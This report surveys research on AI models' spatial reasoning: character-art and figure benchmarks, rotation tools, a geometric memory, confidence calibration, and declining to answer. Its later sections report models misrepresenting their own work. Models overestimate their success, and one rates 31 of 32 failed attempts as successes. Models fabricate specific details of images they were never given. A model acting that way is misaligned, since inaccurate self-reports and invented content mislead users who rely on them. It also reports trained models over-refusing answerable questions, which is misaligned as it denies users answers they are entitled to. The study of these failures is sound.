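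These results are from 2024, and the models have changed greatly since. Drawing can also hurt performance, as it did when generating images lowered o3's score on figures built from letters.

### The same drawing as text and as an image

Researchers can give a model the same drawing made of keyboard characters as either text or an image. For *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) collected 3,526 such drawings by artists and asked models to choose what each one showed from a list of options. They presented the drawings as text, as images, or as both, and later added models as new as GPT-5.

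GPT-5 scored 87.81% with images, and people averaged 98.33%. Text was the hardest format for models, although GPT-5 also scored highest there, 19.96 percentage points above the text-trained DeepSeek-V3. The best text-trained models still beat the 25% expected from guessing, so they can recover some of the shape from the characters alone.

Models given text did best on small drawings. A dog's eyes and nose may sit in one short run of characters, which a model can learn to associate with dogs. In a large drawing, the same features spread over many rows. Models given images did best on large drawings, presumably because these look more like ordinary pictures.

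Every model did worse when given both the text and the image than when given the image alone, by up to 12.23 points. The two inputs contain the same drawing, so the text added no information about it and apparently interfered.

Being able to read the characters in an image can also make it harder for a model to recognize the shape they form. Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal model, scored 34.83% on the images at normal resolution and 52.32% at a resolution too low to make out individual characters. Jia and colleagues suggest that heavy training on reading text in images has made open models worse at recognizing shapes made out of text. The older Qwen-VL, which was of similar size, also scored 52.32%.

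### Multimodal models and simple figures

Training on images doesn't guarantee accurate vision. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four multimodal models on seven simple tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross or deciding whether two circles overlap. The models averaged 58.07% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. The models did worst when shapes were close together or overlapped, which is a serious weakness if a model has to copy the junctions of a letter from a picture.

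Most of that gap has since closed. Alibaba's Qwen team lists a score of 96.9% on the same test for Qwen3.5-27B, an open multimodal model from 2026. It lists 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini.

*Hyperphantasia* (Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds of harder puzzle, which require a model to complete a figure instead of just inspecting it. In one, the model sees a grid of numbered dots and a list of dots to connect, and has to name the digits the lines would form. In another, it has to recognize an object from dots along its outline. In the other two, it sees part of a triangle's side or part of a thrown ball's path and has to work out where the side or path leads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the hardest level, including results for a newer model the researchers added later.

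| Puzzle | People | Gemini 3 Pro | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from connected dots | 100 | 96 | 85 | 0 |
| Object from its outline | 95.2 | 68 | 64 | 59 |
| Rest of a straight side | 89.3 | 43 | 23 | 24 |
| Rest of a ball's path | 52.3 | 24 | 33 | 27 |

Guessing would score 25% on everything except the digit puzzles. The researchers tried some of the digit puzzles themselves, found them trivial, and assumed that humans would score 100%.

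Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect score on digits is weaker evidence of visualization than it seems, because a model could learn which lists of connections go with which digits, as Sepehri and colleagues point out. Extending a line leaves less room for recall and requires accurate vision. At the hardest level, only 40% of the side is visible, so the whole side is 2.5 times as long as the visible part. If the model places the start correctly but misjudges the end of the visible part by one pixel to the side, its estimate of the corner will be off by 2.5 pixels. A person with a ruler or a program given the exact coordinates would have little trouble with this.

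Training on the puzzles helped only when it ruled out shortcuts. After training on easy lines, a small Qwen model scored 95% on those but 9% on medium ones. It had learned to choose the point nearest to the visible line, which is usually right when only a small piece is missing. Training on easy and medium ball paths raised the same model's score on the hardest ball paths from 18% to 44%.

### A tool that rotates objects

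A program can rotate an object for a model that has trouble imagining the rotation. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 with such a program on 40 problems. Each problem shows a stack of cubes and three others, one of which is not a rotated version of the original. The model could issue a command such as "left:30" and receive a picture of the turned object, and could do so repeatedly within the limits of the exercise.

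Without the tool, GPT-5.2 solved 50% of the 40 problems. With it, the model solved between 50% and 62.5% across ten runs, so its best run had only five more correct answers. People score about 79% without any tool.

GPT-5.2 used the tool mostly to look at the stacks from more sides. It then described them in words, counting cubes and listing which ones stuck out, and compared the descriptions. Hayashi and Hirata never observed it turning one stack until it matched another, which is what Shepard and Metzler's participants reported doing in their heads.

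Adding a reset command that returned every object to a standard position made stacks with the same shape look identical. GPT-5.2's score then rose sharply, to between 85% and 97.5%, so the model could compare the stacks well enough once the command had lined them up.

### Perception, control or reasoning?

The success with the reset command suggests that controlling the tool is the weak stage, but control depends on perception. To choose the next turn, a model has to judge how the current view differs from the target view. Hayashi and Hirata tested this judgment by showing GPT-5.2 an object before and after a turn of 15 degrees. The model named the direction correctly for one of six turns. When it had to use the tool to rotate one view into another, it succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. VGGT, a model trained to estimate camera positions, succeeded in 41. Since VGGT has the same general architecture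 as a language model, Hayashi and Hirata suspect that training explains the difference.

The digit puzzles in *Hyperphantasia* separate recognizing a figure from constructing it more cleanly, because the lines can be drawn in advance. Drawing them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51% to 98%, so it could already recognize the digits but had failed to construct them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1% without the lines and 0% with them. Because it could not recognize even the finished figure, its failure without the lines is not evidence about whether it can imagine one.

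*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) examined a model's internals to find where it fails. It showed models two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 colored cubes and asked how many cubes there were of each color. People got every color right 93.3% of the time, and the best of sixteen models did so 7.2% of the time. Requiring every color to be right is a harsh standard, but the models' individual counts were also poor. On average, the twelve open models made larger errors than they would have by always guessing the typical count for each color.

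Qwen3.5-27B answered 3.0% of these questions correctly. Yet a probe on the image information that enters its language component recovered all the counts for 65.0% of the objects. As with probes on text, this doesn't prove that the model could readily use the information, since the probe had 800 practice objects to learn to count from. But training only the language component on the same number of objects, with the visual part unchanged, raised the model's own score to 68.6%, so the visual part had already been supplying enough information to reach that score.

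The trained model still didn't use its knowledge consistently. When asked which colors were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. It could reason from written counts, but it often failed to work out those counts when a question required them without asking for them.

Jia and colleagues found the opposite with character art. Training only the language component of Qwen2.5-VL raised its score from 34.83% to just 35.99%, while training only the visual component raised it to 75.48%. The weak stage therefore depends on the model and the task, so "models can't visualize" is too vague to be a useful diagnosis.

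Newer models do better when they can use tools while reasoning. Qwen lists scores with and without a tool labeled "CI", probably a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs, for example to enlarge part of an image. With CI, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 34.8% to 44.6% on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills; from 42.3% to 59.8% on TIR-Bench, a test of reasoning with image tools; and from 89.0% to 93.7% on V*, which asks about small details in large pictures.

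Alibaba Cloud lists BabyVision scores of 52.3% for the largest Qwen3.5 model with the tool and 43.3% without it. It also lists 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models already have successors, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the visual One Stroke puzzles that GPT-5.5 had failed. This suggests that scores from early 2026 understate what the leading models can now do with pictures.

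### A geometric memory

Magnan and Kozlowski think spatial knowledge doesn't have to come from images. Citing people born blind, they designed their separate memory for Qwen3-1.7B, a text-trained model, to give it something closer to touch than to sight.

Their memory holds 37 numbers for each object. Five give its position, angle and size:

(x, y, cos θ, sin θ, s)

Storing the angle as a cosine and a sine gives nearby angles, such as 359 degrees and 1 degree, nearly the same values. The other 32 numbers encode the object's outline, which a separate small network compresses from 128 points around the edge. The model receives these numbers as a kind of token, alongside the tokens for words, so it doesn't have to spell out "0.35" one piece at a time.

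A new object's entry in the memory starts as all zeros. When the model reads a description, it outputs changes to these numbers, and the program adds them to the memory. An instruction to move a cup to the right should change x but not the outline. Before the final question, the model outputs a special marker that masks all earlier text, so it has to answer using only the final contents of the memory.

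Magnan and Kozlowski checked this by replacing those contents on 300 problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Final contents of the memory | All problems | Naming a shape | Position | Contact and gaps | Puzzles with several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71 | 100 | 98 | 55 | 64 |
| Correct values | 70 | 100 | 96 | 58 | 61 |
| Zeros | 38 | 0 | 54 | 30 | 41 |
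| Random values | 36 | 0 | 57 | 26 | 39 |

The drop with zeros or random values shows that the answers depend on the memory, though the mask almost guarantees this by removing every other source. The lack of improvement with correct values is more informative. The model already tracked the objects accurately, and its errors came from reading the result. Even with a perfect record of two outlines, it often gave the wrong answer about whether they touched.

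The memory also worked when descriptions contained no numbers. On 200 problems that gave only relations such as "left of", the model answered every yes-or-no question correctly. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers replaced the memory's contents.

Some knowledge of shape came from the original text training. Magnan and Kozlowski taught the model to link 2,840 nouns with about 50 simple outlines, then tested it on 32 nouns they had left out. It chose the right basic outline for 74% of them, including a domed one for "umbrella". Blind people seem to infer an animal's shape from related animals in a similar way. This is also a modest form of grounding, but people linked the words to the shapes by labeling the nouns by hand.

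These results don't show that the memory is better than reasoning in words. Testing that would require comparing it with a second copy of Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the same problems but allowed to write out coordinates. The additions also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary English.

The model is also limited to two dimensions and to shapes that keep their form, and it lets objects pass through one another as they move. It produces new outlines by blending those it already has, so it did poorly on a heart, a spoon and a T-shape, shapes it had no outlines for. An outline also doesn't record where strokes join. Such a memory might help a model turn a D on its side and attach a J, but to find an Euler path, the model would still have to recover the letter's lines and junctions from its outline.

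## Can models predict when they will fail?

Models still fail at many spatial tasks, even with pictures, tools or a separate memory. These failures would matter less if models warned users about them. For example, someone planning to bend a capital R from a single piece of wire could get a second opinion if the model warned that one stroke might not be enough.

### Predicting, rating and declining

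A model can predict its chance of success before it starts, rate its answer afterward, or decline to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts hedging, saying "I don't know", and asking for clarification as ways of declining. A prediction helps a user decide whether to let the model try. A later rating can draw on the attempt itself. For example, a model that has written out a route through the house can detect that it used one wall twice.

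A model's confidence before reasoning can differ from its confidence afterward, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state both. Training each estimate toward its own target mattered most on tasks unlike those in the training data.

Predictions are also hard to obtain from models that write reasoning tokens. If a user asks such a model whether it could trace an R, it may trace the letter first and then report how the attempt went.

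### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each try to name the fewest strokes needed to write each of ten letters. Both get six right and four wrong, but they state their confidence differently.

| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Average confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.24 |
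| Model B | 95% | 85% | 91% | 1 | 0.29 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on these letters, because its stated confidence is 60% and 60% of its answers are right. But its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Model B's confidence implies about nine right answers, which makes it overconfident by 31 percentage points. Its discrimination is still perfect, because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. A user who distrusted answers with confidence below 90% would catch all four mistakes.

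AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Model A has ties in all 24, so its AUROC is 0.5, and Model B gives the success a higher confidence in all 24, so its AUROC is 1.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of

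(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Model B does worse than that, even though its confidence is more useful for finding mistakes.

### The imagined-letter task

McCarty and Morales asked people and models to name figures assembled from letters. People gave some form of "I don't know" in 54 of their 1,500 answers. The models never did so in more than 2,000 answers, although some, such as the text-trained Qwen 3, performed very badly.

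The models therefore expressed no doubt unprompted. They may still have had information about their chances of success, but McCarty and Morales did not ask for their confidence. Developers train models to answer questions, and guessing is the better policy on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". People also guessed often. They admitted ignorance in only 3.6% of their answers, and some of those may have come from people who wanted to move on.

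The human participants rated how identifiable each imagined figure was, from 1 to 5, and McCarty and Morales used these ratings to estimate how difficult the instructions were. Asking the models for the same rating and comparing it with their grades would have been an easy and fairer way to measure their discrimination.

McCarty and Morales also asked the open models to name the imagined object without giving them any instructions. The replies included "blank slate" and "artificial neuron", which McCarty and Morales interpret as some ability to give ambiguous answers under uncertainty. "Blank slate" is a reasonable answer when there is no object to name, but "artificial neuron" looks more like confabulation.

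### Impossible puzzles and hidden objects

The house without its roof has no Euler path, so "impossible" is a correct answer to that puzzle and doesn't count as declining. Declining is appropriate when the question lacks necessary information or the problem is too hard for the model. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell an impossible puzzle from one that is too hard for them. The puzzles include mazes and Hamilton paths, which visit every point once. The table shows percentages for puzzles given as text. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 are multimodal, and the others are text-trained.

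| Model | Hamilton paths: solvable ones solved | Hamilton paths: impossible ones recognized | Hard mazes: solvable ones solved | Hard mazes: impossible ones recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 50.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.0 | 56.5 | 13.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 55.0 | 96.5 | 65.8 | 89.0 |

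The best models were good at recognizing impossible puzzles, but this is knowledge about the puzzle and not about their own abilities. To train Qwen3-4B to recognize its limits as well, Peng and colleagues let it say that a puzzle was beyond its capabilities. That reply earned a reward proportional to

τ − β

where β is the share of the model's attempts at the puzzle that were correct, and τ is a target that rose during training. With τ at 0.8, a model that solved two attempts out of eight would gain by declining, since 0.8 − 0.25 is positive. A model that solved all eight would lose by it.

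By contrast, training only on solvable puzzles raised the share of them that Llama 3 8B, a text-trained model, solved from 15.9% to 39.6%, but lowered its recognition of impossible ones from 34.6% to 4.1%. If most training problems have answers, models may learn to produce an answer whether or not one exists. This could help explain why no model answered "I don't know" about the imagined letters.

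Recognizing that a puzzle is impossible also takes reasoning. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) showed multimodal models pictures of mazes, 28 of which had no route. GPT-5.4 reported a route in 25 of those 28 without reasoning tokens and in 6 with a medium allowance of them. On ten larger mazes, GPT-5.5 recognized all three impossible ones but also wrongly called a maze with a 41-step route impossible.

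*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight multimodal models decline unanswerable spatial questions and answer the rest. The models saw rooms in which furniture hid some of the objects, and could choose "Cannot determine" as an answer. GPT-5-mini answered 66.2% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 8.4% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-4o declined 63.6% of the unanswerable questions but got only 43.7% of the answerable ones right, so it may have declined more often whether or not a question was answerable. When told to check what was visible, GPT-5-mini declined 30.4% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 54.7%.

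The models often had the knowledge they needed to decline to answer. When asked directly, they were good at judging whether an object was visible. In a related task about the sizes of objects seen at misleading angles, GPT-5.4 picked the most informative of five views 70.9% of the time. When it first had to decide whether the current view was good enough, it succeeded only 28.5% of the time.

### Evidence from programming tasks

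A search of preprints found no study of models' confidence in tracing letters or Euler paths. The best evidence on whether models can predict failure before attempting a task comes from programming, so any conclusion about shapes is an inference from that work. Earlier research, such as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), mostly used factual questions.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Some of the Llama models are text-trained and most of the others are multimodal, but all the prompts were text. Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning tokens so that no model could solve a task before predicting. Every model was overconfident, though most were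 better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family, where this ability seemed to improve and overconfidence fell.

Another experiment made failure costly. A model saw nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. On average the model could solve half the tasks, and it saw the results of its earlier attempts. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

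p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so accepting pays when p is above 0.5. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. A model that puts its chances at 80% expects to earn 60 cents from a contract that, at a true 50%, is worth nothing on average.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. They gained mainly by declining more often. Their ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones improved only slightly, and it had been of little use while they accepted nearly everything. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes other tests in which models, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence to their past results.

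Barkan and colleagues also had ten models estimate their chances of success after each step of longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the tasks progressed. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step, and models that used reasoning tokens did no better than the others. If the same holds for spatial procedures, working through the steps won't reliably help a model detect a mistake in them.

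Newer models are also overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict, from a text description alone, whether they could complete tasks on a computer's command line. The largest, GLM-5.2, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

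On the easier set, GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21, while the two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by predicting a 50% chance of success every time. GLM-5.2 would also have scored slightly better, about 0.20, by always predicting its average success rate of 73%, but that would have required knowing the rate in advance.

Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on one task and then failed all 32 attempts. On another, it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its low prediction was sensible. But when it judged those attempts afterwards, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes.

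Telling successes from failures better than chance doesn't require self-knowledge either, because a model may just know which tasks most models find hard. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 leading models on six benchmarks. Once Moran removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. A model that is confident about an R and doubtful about a rare Chinese character could be right about both without knowing anything specific about itself.

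The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models judge their own answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models that reason rate their finished answers more accurately than models that don't. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that on questions models got wrong however long they reasoned, more reasoning made them more confident. Calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. These findings are compatible if reasoning tends to raise confidence whether or not the answer is right. If so, a model that has put the leg of an R in the wrong place could become more confident by reasoning carefully about the wrong letter.

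Models are overconfident in so many settings that they are probably overconfident about spatial procedures too. It is harder to predict how well they would tell the questions they will get right from the ones they will get wrong, because a question about a familiar letter can look easy even when the answer depends on an unusual detail of the typeface.

### Checks that need no self-knowledge

A user can also test an answer without relying on the model's opinion of it. Huang and colleagues compared a model's answer to a question about a layout with its drawing of that layout in keyboard characters. A program can extract the relation from the drawing and compare it with the model's answer, without needing the correct answer. The table gives percentages for text-trained models that answered first and drew afterwards in the same reply. The last column follows from the other three.

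| Model | All answers: right | Drawing and answer agree | Right when they agree | Right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.3 | 75.9 | 97.0 | 86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.1 | 65.2 | 87.6 | 40 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.1 | 46.1 | 88.5 | 56 |
| Qwen3 30B, trained to draw | 82.5 | 73.2 | 97.5 | 42 |

For all four models, agreement between the answer and the drawing is a good sign that the answer is right. Disagreement is a strong sign that the answer is wrong for Llama, but a weak one for gpt-oss-20b, whose answers are usually right even when its drawings are wrong.

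Checking a model's answer against its drawing works best when neither influences the other. When Qwen3 30B answered in one turn and drew in the next, the two agreed 50.8% of the time, and 88.8% of those answers were right. When it drew first, agreement rose to 58.6%, but only 75.7% of the matching answers were right, presumably because the model was reading its answers off faulty drawings. For an R, a tester could ask for the drawing and the list of junctions in separate conversations.

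Repeated sampling is simpler, since a user just asks the same question several times and sees how often the answers match. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Repeated sampling can expose answers that a model makes up afresh each time, but it misses errors that the model repeats. For example, a model that always attaches the leg of the R to the stem will be consistently wrong about a typeface where the leg starts on the bowl.

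Testers can catch some of these errors by changing the question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues showed models photographs of 35 pairs of objects from different angles and asked which object was larger. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23. At least one answer in each contradiction must be wrong, so a tester can detect the error without measuring the objects. Similarly, a tester could ask how many strokes are needed to draw an R and its mirror image, since both need the same number.

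An outside measurement helps predict a model's errors only if it is informative enough. Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, tested BLIP-2, an old multimodal model, on questions such as whether one object was to the left of another. A method based on stated confidence and agreement across prompts had an AUROC of 0.503, almost exactly chance. Checking the answers against positions from an object detector did no better, at 0.493. Combining those positions with three other signals, including how much the objects overlapped, raised the AUROC to 0.674.

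Code can provide a much stronger check for Euler paths. This program counts the line ends at each point of an R whose leg starts on the bowl:

```
lines = ["ab", "bc", "cd", "db", "de"]
odd = [p for p in "abcde"
       if sum(line.count(p) for line in lines) % 2]
print(odd)
```

It prints the four odd points, a, b, d and e, however confident the model was that an Euler path existed.

A program that checks routes also makes repeated sampling more useful. If a model finds a valid route 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts will include at least one valid route about 92% of the time, and the program will identify it. Without such a program, a person or model has to choose among the attempts. On the easier command-line tasks that Suvarna and colleagues used, at least one of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts succeeded 85.0% of the time. The chosen attempt succeeded 54.2% of the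 time when Qwen3.5-9B chose, 64.6% when GLM-5.2 chose, and 42.0% when the choice was random.

No program of this kind can check whether the list of lines matches the letter the user had in mind. To check that, the user needs to see what shape the model assumed.

### A well-judged answer about R

Suppose someone asks whether a pen can draw a capital R without lifting or retracing. A good answer would state the assumed shape, the rule, the route and whatever doubt remains:

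> Yes, if the leg starts where the bowl meets the stem. I don't know which form of the letter you have in mind, so I'll assume it does. You can start at the foot of the stem, go up to the top, round the bowl to the stem, and down the leg. This works because the two feet are the only points where an odd number of lines meet, and a connected figure with exactly two such points can be drawn in one stroke. If the leg in your typeface starts further along the bowl, there are four such points and you'll need two strokes.

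The user can check every part of this answer against the actual letter. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, would count this answer, but not a plain "yes", as an appropriate response to an ambiguous question, because it acknowledges the ambiguity and covers both possibilities.

The term "Euler path" can also be ambiguous. *On Euler Paths and the Maximum Degree Growth* (2026) requires an Euler path to end at a different point from where it starts, so there must be exactly two odd points, not zero. This makes no difference for R. For O, a careful answer would be that the pen can draw the letter in one stroke and returns to its starting point, whatever the user calls that route.

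If the user wanted a single probability that R can be drawn in one stroke, it should depend almost entirely on the typeface, because the rule is certain. A model that assigns a 60% chance to the user meaning an R with its leg at the junction should give 60% as its answer. Further reasoning about line ends should not change that number, but a picture of the letter could.

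## When a model says it pictured or traced something, is the report true?

A user can check a model's list of strokes or its route against an actual letter R, but this doesn't verify the model's added claim that it pictured the letter and followed it with an imaginary pen.

A report about a shape can be false in at least three ways:

| What is false | Sentence a model might write | Where to check |
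|---|---|---|
| The shape | "The loop of a lowercase b is to the left of its stem." | The glyph |
| The existence of an image | "In the picture you attached, the R has a curved leg." | The prompt |
| The process | "I turned the letter over in my mind and traced it from the foot." | The model's activations and written working |

The model's description of its process is the hardest part of the report to check, partly because "pictured" may be only a figure of speech, as in "I see what you mean". Leaving conscious experience aside, we can usefully ask whether the model's answer depended on a layout of the letter in its activations or written steps.

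### Images that nobody supplied

A mirage is a model's description of an image that it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent multimodal models 200 questions about pictures without the pictures. The questions covered 20 subjects, including X-rays, handwriting and floor plans. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the picture was missing or expressing any doubt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

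The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. It gave the language of a nonexistent newspaper as Spanish at one reasoning setting, where it also quoted the headlines, and as Chinese at another.

GPT-5 graded a reply as a mirage unless it expressed doubt or mentioned the missing picture, so a reply that drew on general knowledge and described nothing visual could also count. The rates also come from tests through the API. Models detected the missing picture more often in ordinary chat apps, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage.

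Many answers given without pictures were correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of this is guessing, since one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, where random answers would keep at least half of any score. But guessing doesn't explain all of it. On microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the pictures and 61.5% with them.

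The paper overstates its result when it claims that, in every case, models' scores without images were higher than the gain from adding them. By its own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on the microscopy questions without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

GPT-5.1 generally did worse when it was told that the picture was missing and asked for a best guess. On a benchmark of 30 academic subjects, it did worse with this prompt in 23 subjects and better in 5. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present. However, the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which might have changed the answers too.

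The researchers describe the accounts that models gave without pictures as indistinguishable from accounts based on real pictures. They judged this by reading the replies rather than through a blind comparison. Still, a reader can't tell from a sentence such as "The lungs are clear" whether the model received an X-ray.

Another experiment shows that a model can learn this style from text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-trained model, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible visual explanations of its answers, although it had never processed an image.

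### False pictures or clues in the wording

A model might produce a mirage by forming false visual content in its activations and answering from that, or by picking the most likely answer from the wording of the question. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) calls these mechanisms "spurious images" and "textual biases", respectively. For example, a long case history may point to one disease whatever the scan shows, whereas "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" gives few clues to the answer.

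Researchers gave two open multimodal models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the same questions with and without pictures. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the reply with the picture as mirage-like. If the model replied that it couldn't answer without the picture, they labeled its reply with the picture as not mirage-like. They then trained probes to predict the label from activations recorded while the model had the picture.

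On radiology questions, linear probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A baseline that used only the words of the reply reached 62% and 59%. On questions from academic subjects, the probes reached 65% and 58%, and the baseline reached 58% and 55%. The activations therefore contained some information about the label that the words didn't. But the labels are rough, because a model that reads a normal X-ray correctly may give the same reply as one that guesses "normal".

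Another kind of probe reached 97% by using the difference between the activations with and without the picture. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the label itself depends on how much the two replies differ, and different replies usually produce different activations.

The evidence for two mechanisms is indirect. For Ovis, reading the question raised the probability of the correct answer on the academic and general medical benchmarks but lowered it on the radiology one. Since the wording did not help with radiology, Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the model was using imagined visual content there. But wording can also lead to wrong answers without any visual content, for example if a model has learned that questions about pneumonia usually get a "yes". Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis and did not change any activations to test it.

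### From missing X-rays to letters

These results don't measure how often models' reports about imagined letters are false. A model needs the X-ray to properly answer a question about "this X-ray", but it can answer a typed question about a capital R from what it knows. Describing the usual R isn't a mirage, because the model hasn't claimed to have received a picture.

Visual language is still poor evidence of a visual source. If a text-trained model can write convincing descriptions of X-rays it was never given, it can also write "I can see the leg sloping down to the right" without anything like a picture of the letter. A closer parallel to the missing X-ray would be a question about the strokes of an invented letter that the prompt never describes.

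If spurious images exist, they also make it harder to judge reports of imagined letters. A multimodal model that formed visual content on reading "capital R" might be right, in a limited sense, to report that it pictured the letter, even though it would be wrong to claim that someone had attached a picture.

### Training a model to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* explains why ordinary training permits mirages. In that paper, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) consider how much worse a model does in training if it ignores the image entirely. The extra penalty is

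H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is the lowest average penalty a model can reach from the question alone, and H(A | Q, V) is the lowest it can reach from the question and the image together. Suppose the question is whether the leg of an R is straight, and a picture always settles it. If half the pictures show a straight leg, a model that ignores them pays an average penalty of 0.69, while one that reads them perfectly pays nothing. If 99% show a straight leg, ignoring them costs only 0.06. Training then provides little reason to use the picture.

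Ordinary training data also lack questions with a blank or mismatched image, so training doesn't reward a model for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model instead responds as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany the question. This could explain why Asadi and colleagues found that the medical images models invented tended to show disease, since people often publish scans because something is wrong.

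Their remedy first trains the model to match each question with its correct image rather than with other images. The model then sees each question in four versions: with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same general kind and a wrong image of a different kind. It learns to answer when the image is correct and decline otherwise.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open multimodal models this way, some more than once with different random starting points, for a total of 15 trained versions. Before training, the models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of questions with blank or wrong images. Afterward, they did so on 2.9% to 18.1%. The table shows average results for four trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

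| Input | What went wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Refused to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

But the models also refused questions they should have answered. The four versions of Qwen refused 3.5% to 25.0% of questions that came with the correct image. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The versions with the fewest mirages tended to refuse the most.

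A language model judged which answers were mirages. When people checked a sample of 420 answers, they agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts, so the mirage rates are probably too high both before and after training. The people's labels still ranked the methods they checked in the same order as the model's.

Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the explanation. Training only on correct images raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate at 91.6% on wrong ones. Training on refusals to other unanswerable questions, without wrong images, left the overall rate at 77.3%. A model that has learned to detect blank images may therefore fail to detect that the description of a letter is missing. The matching stage did not reduce mirages by itself, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the model to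 decline when given bad images.

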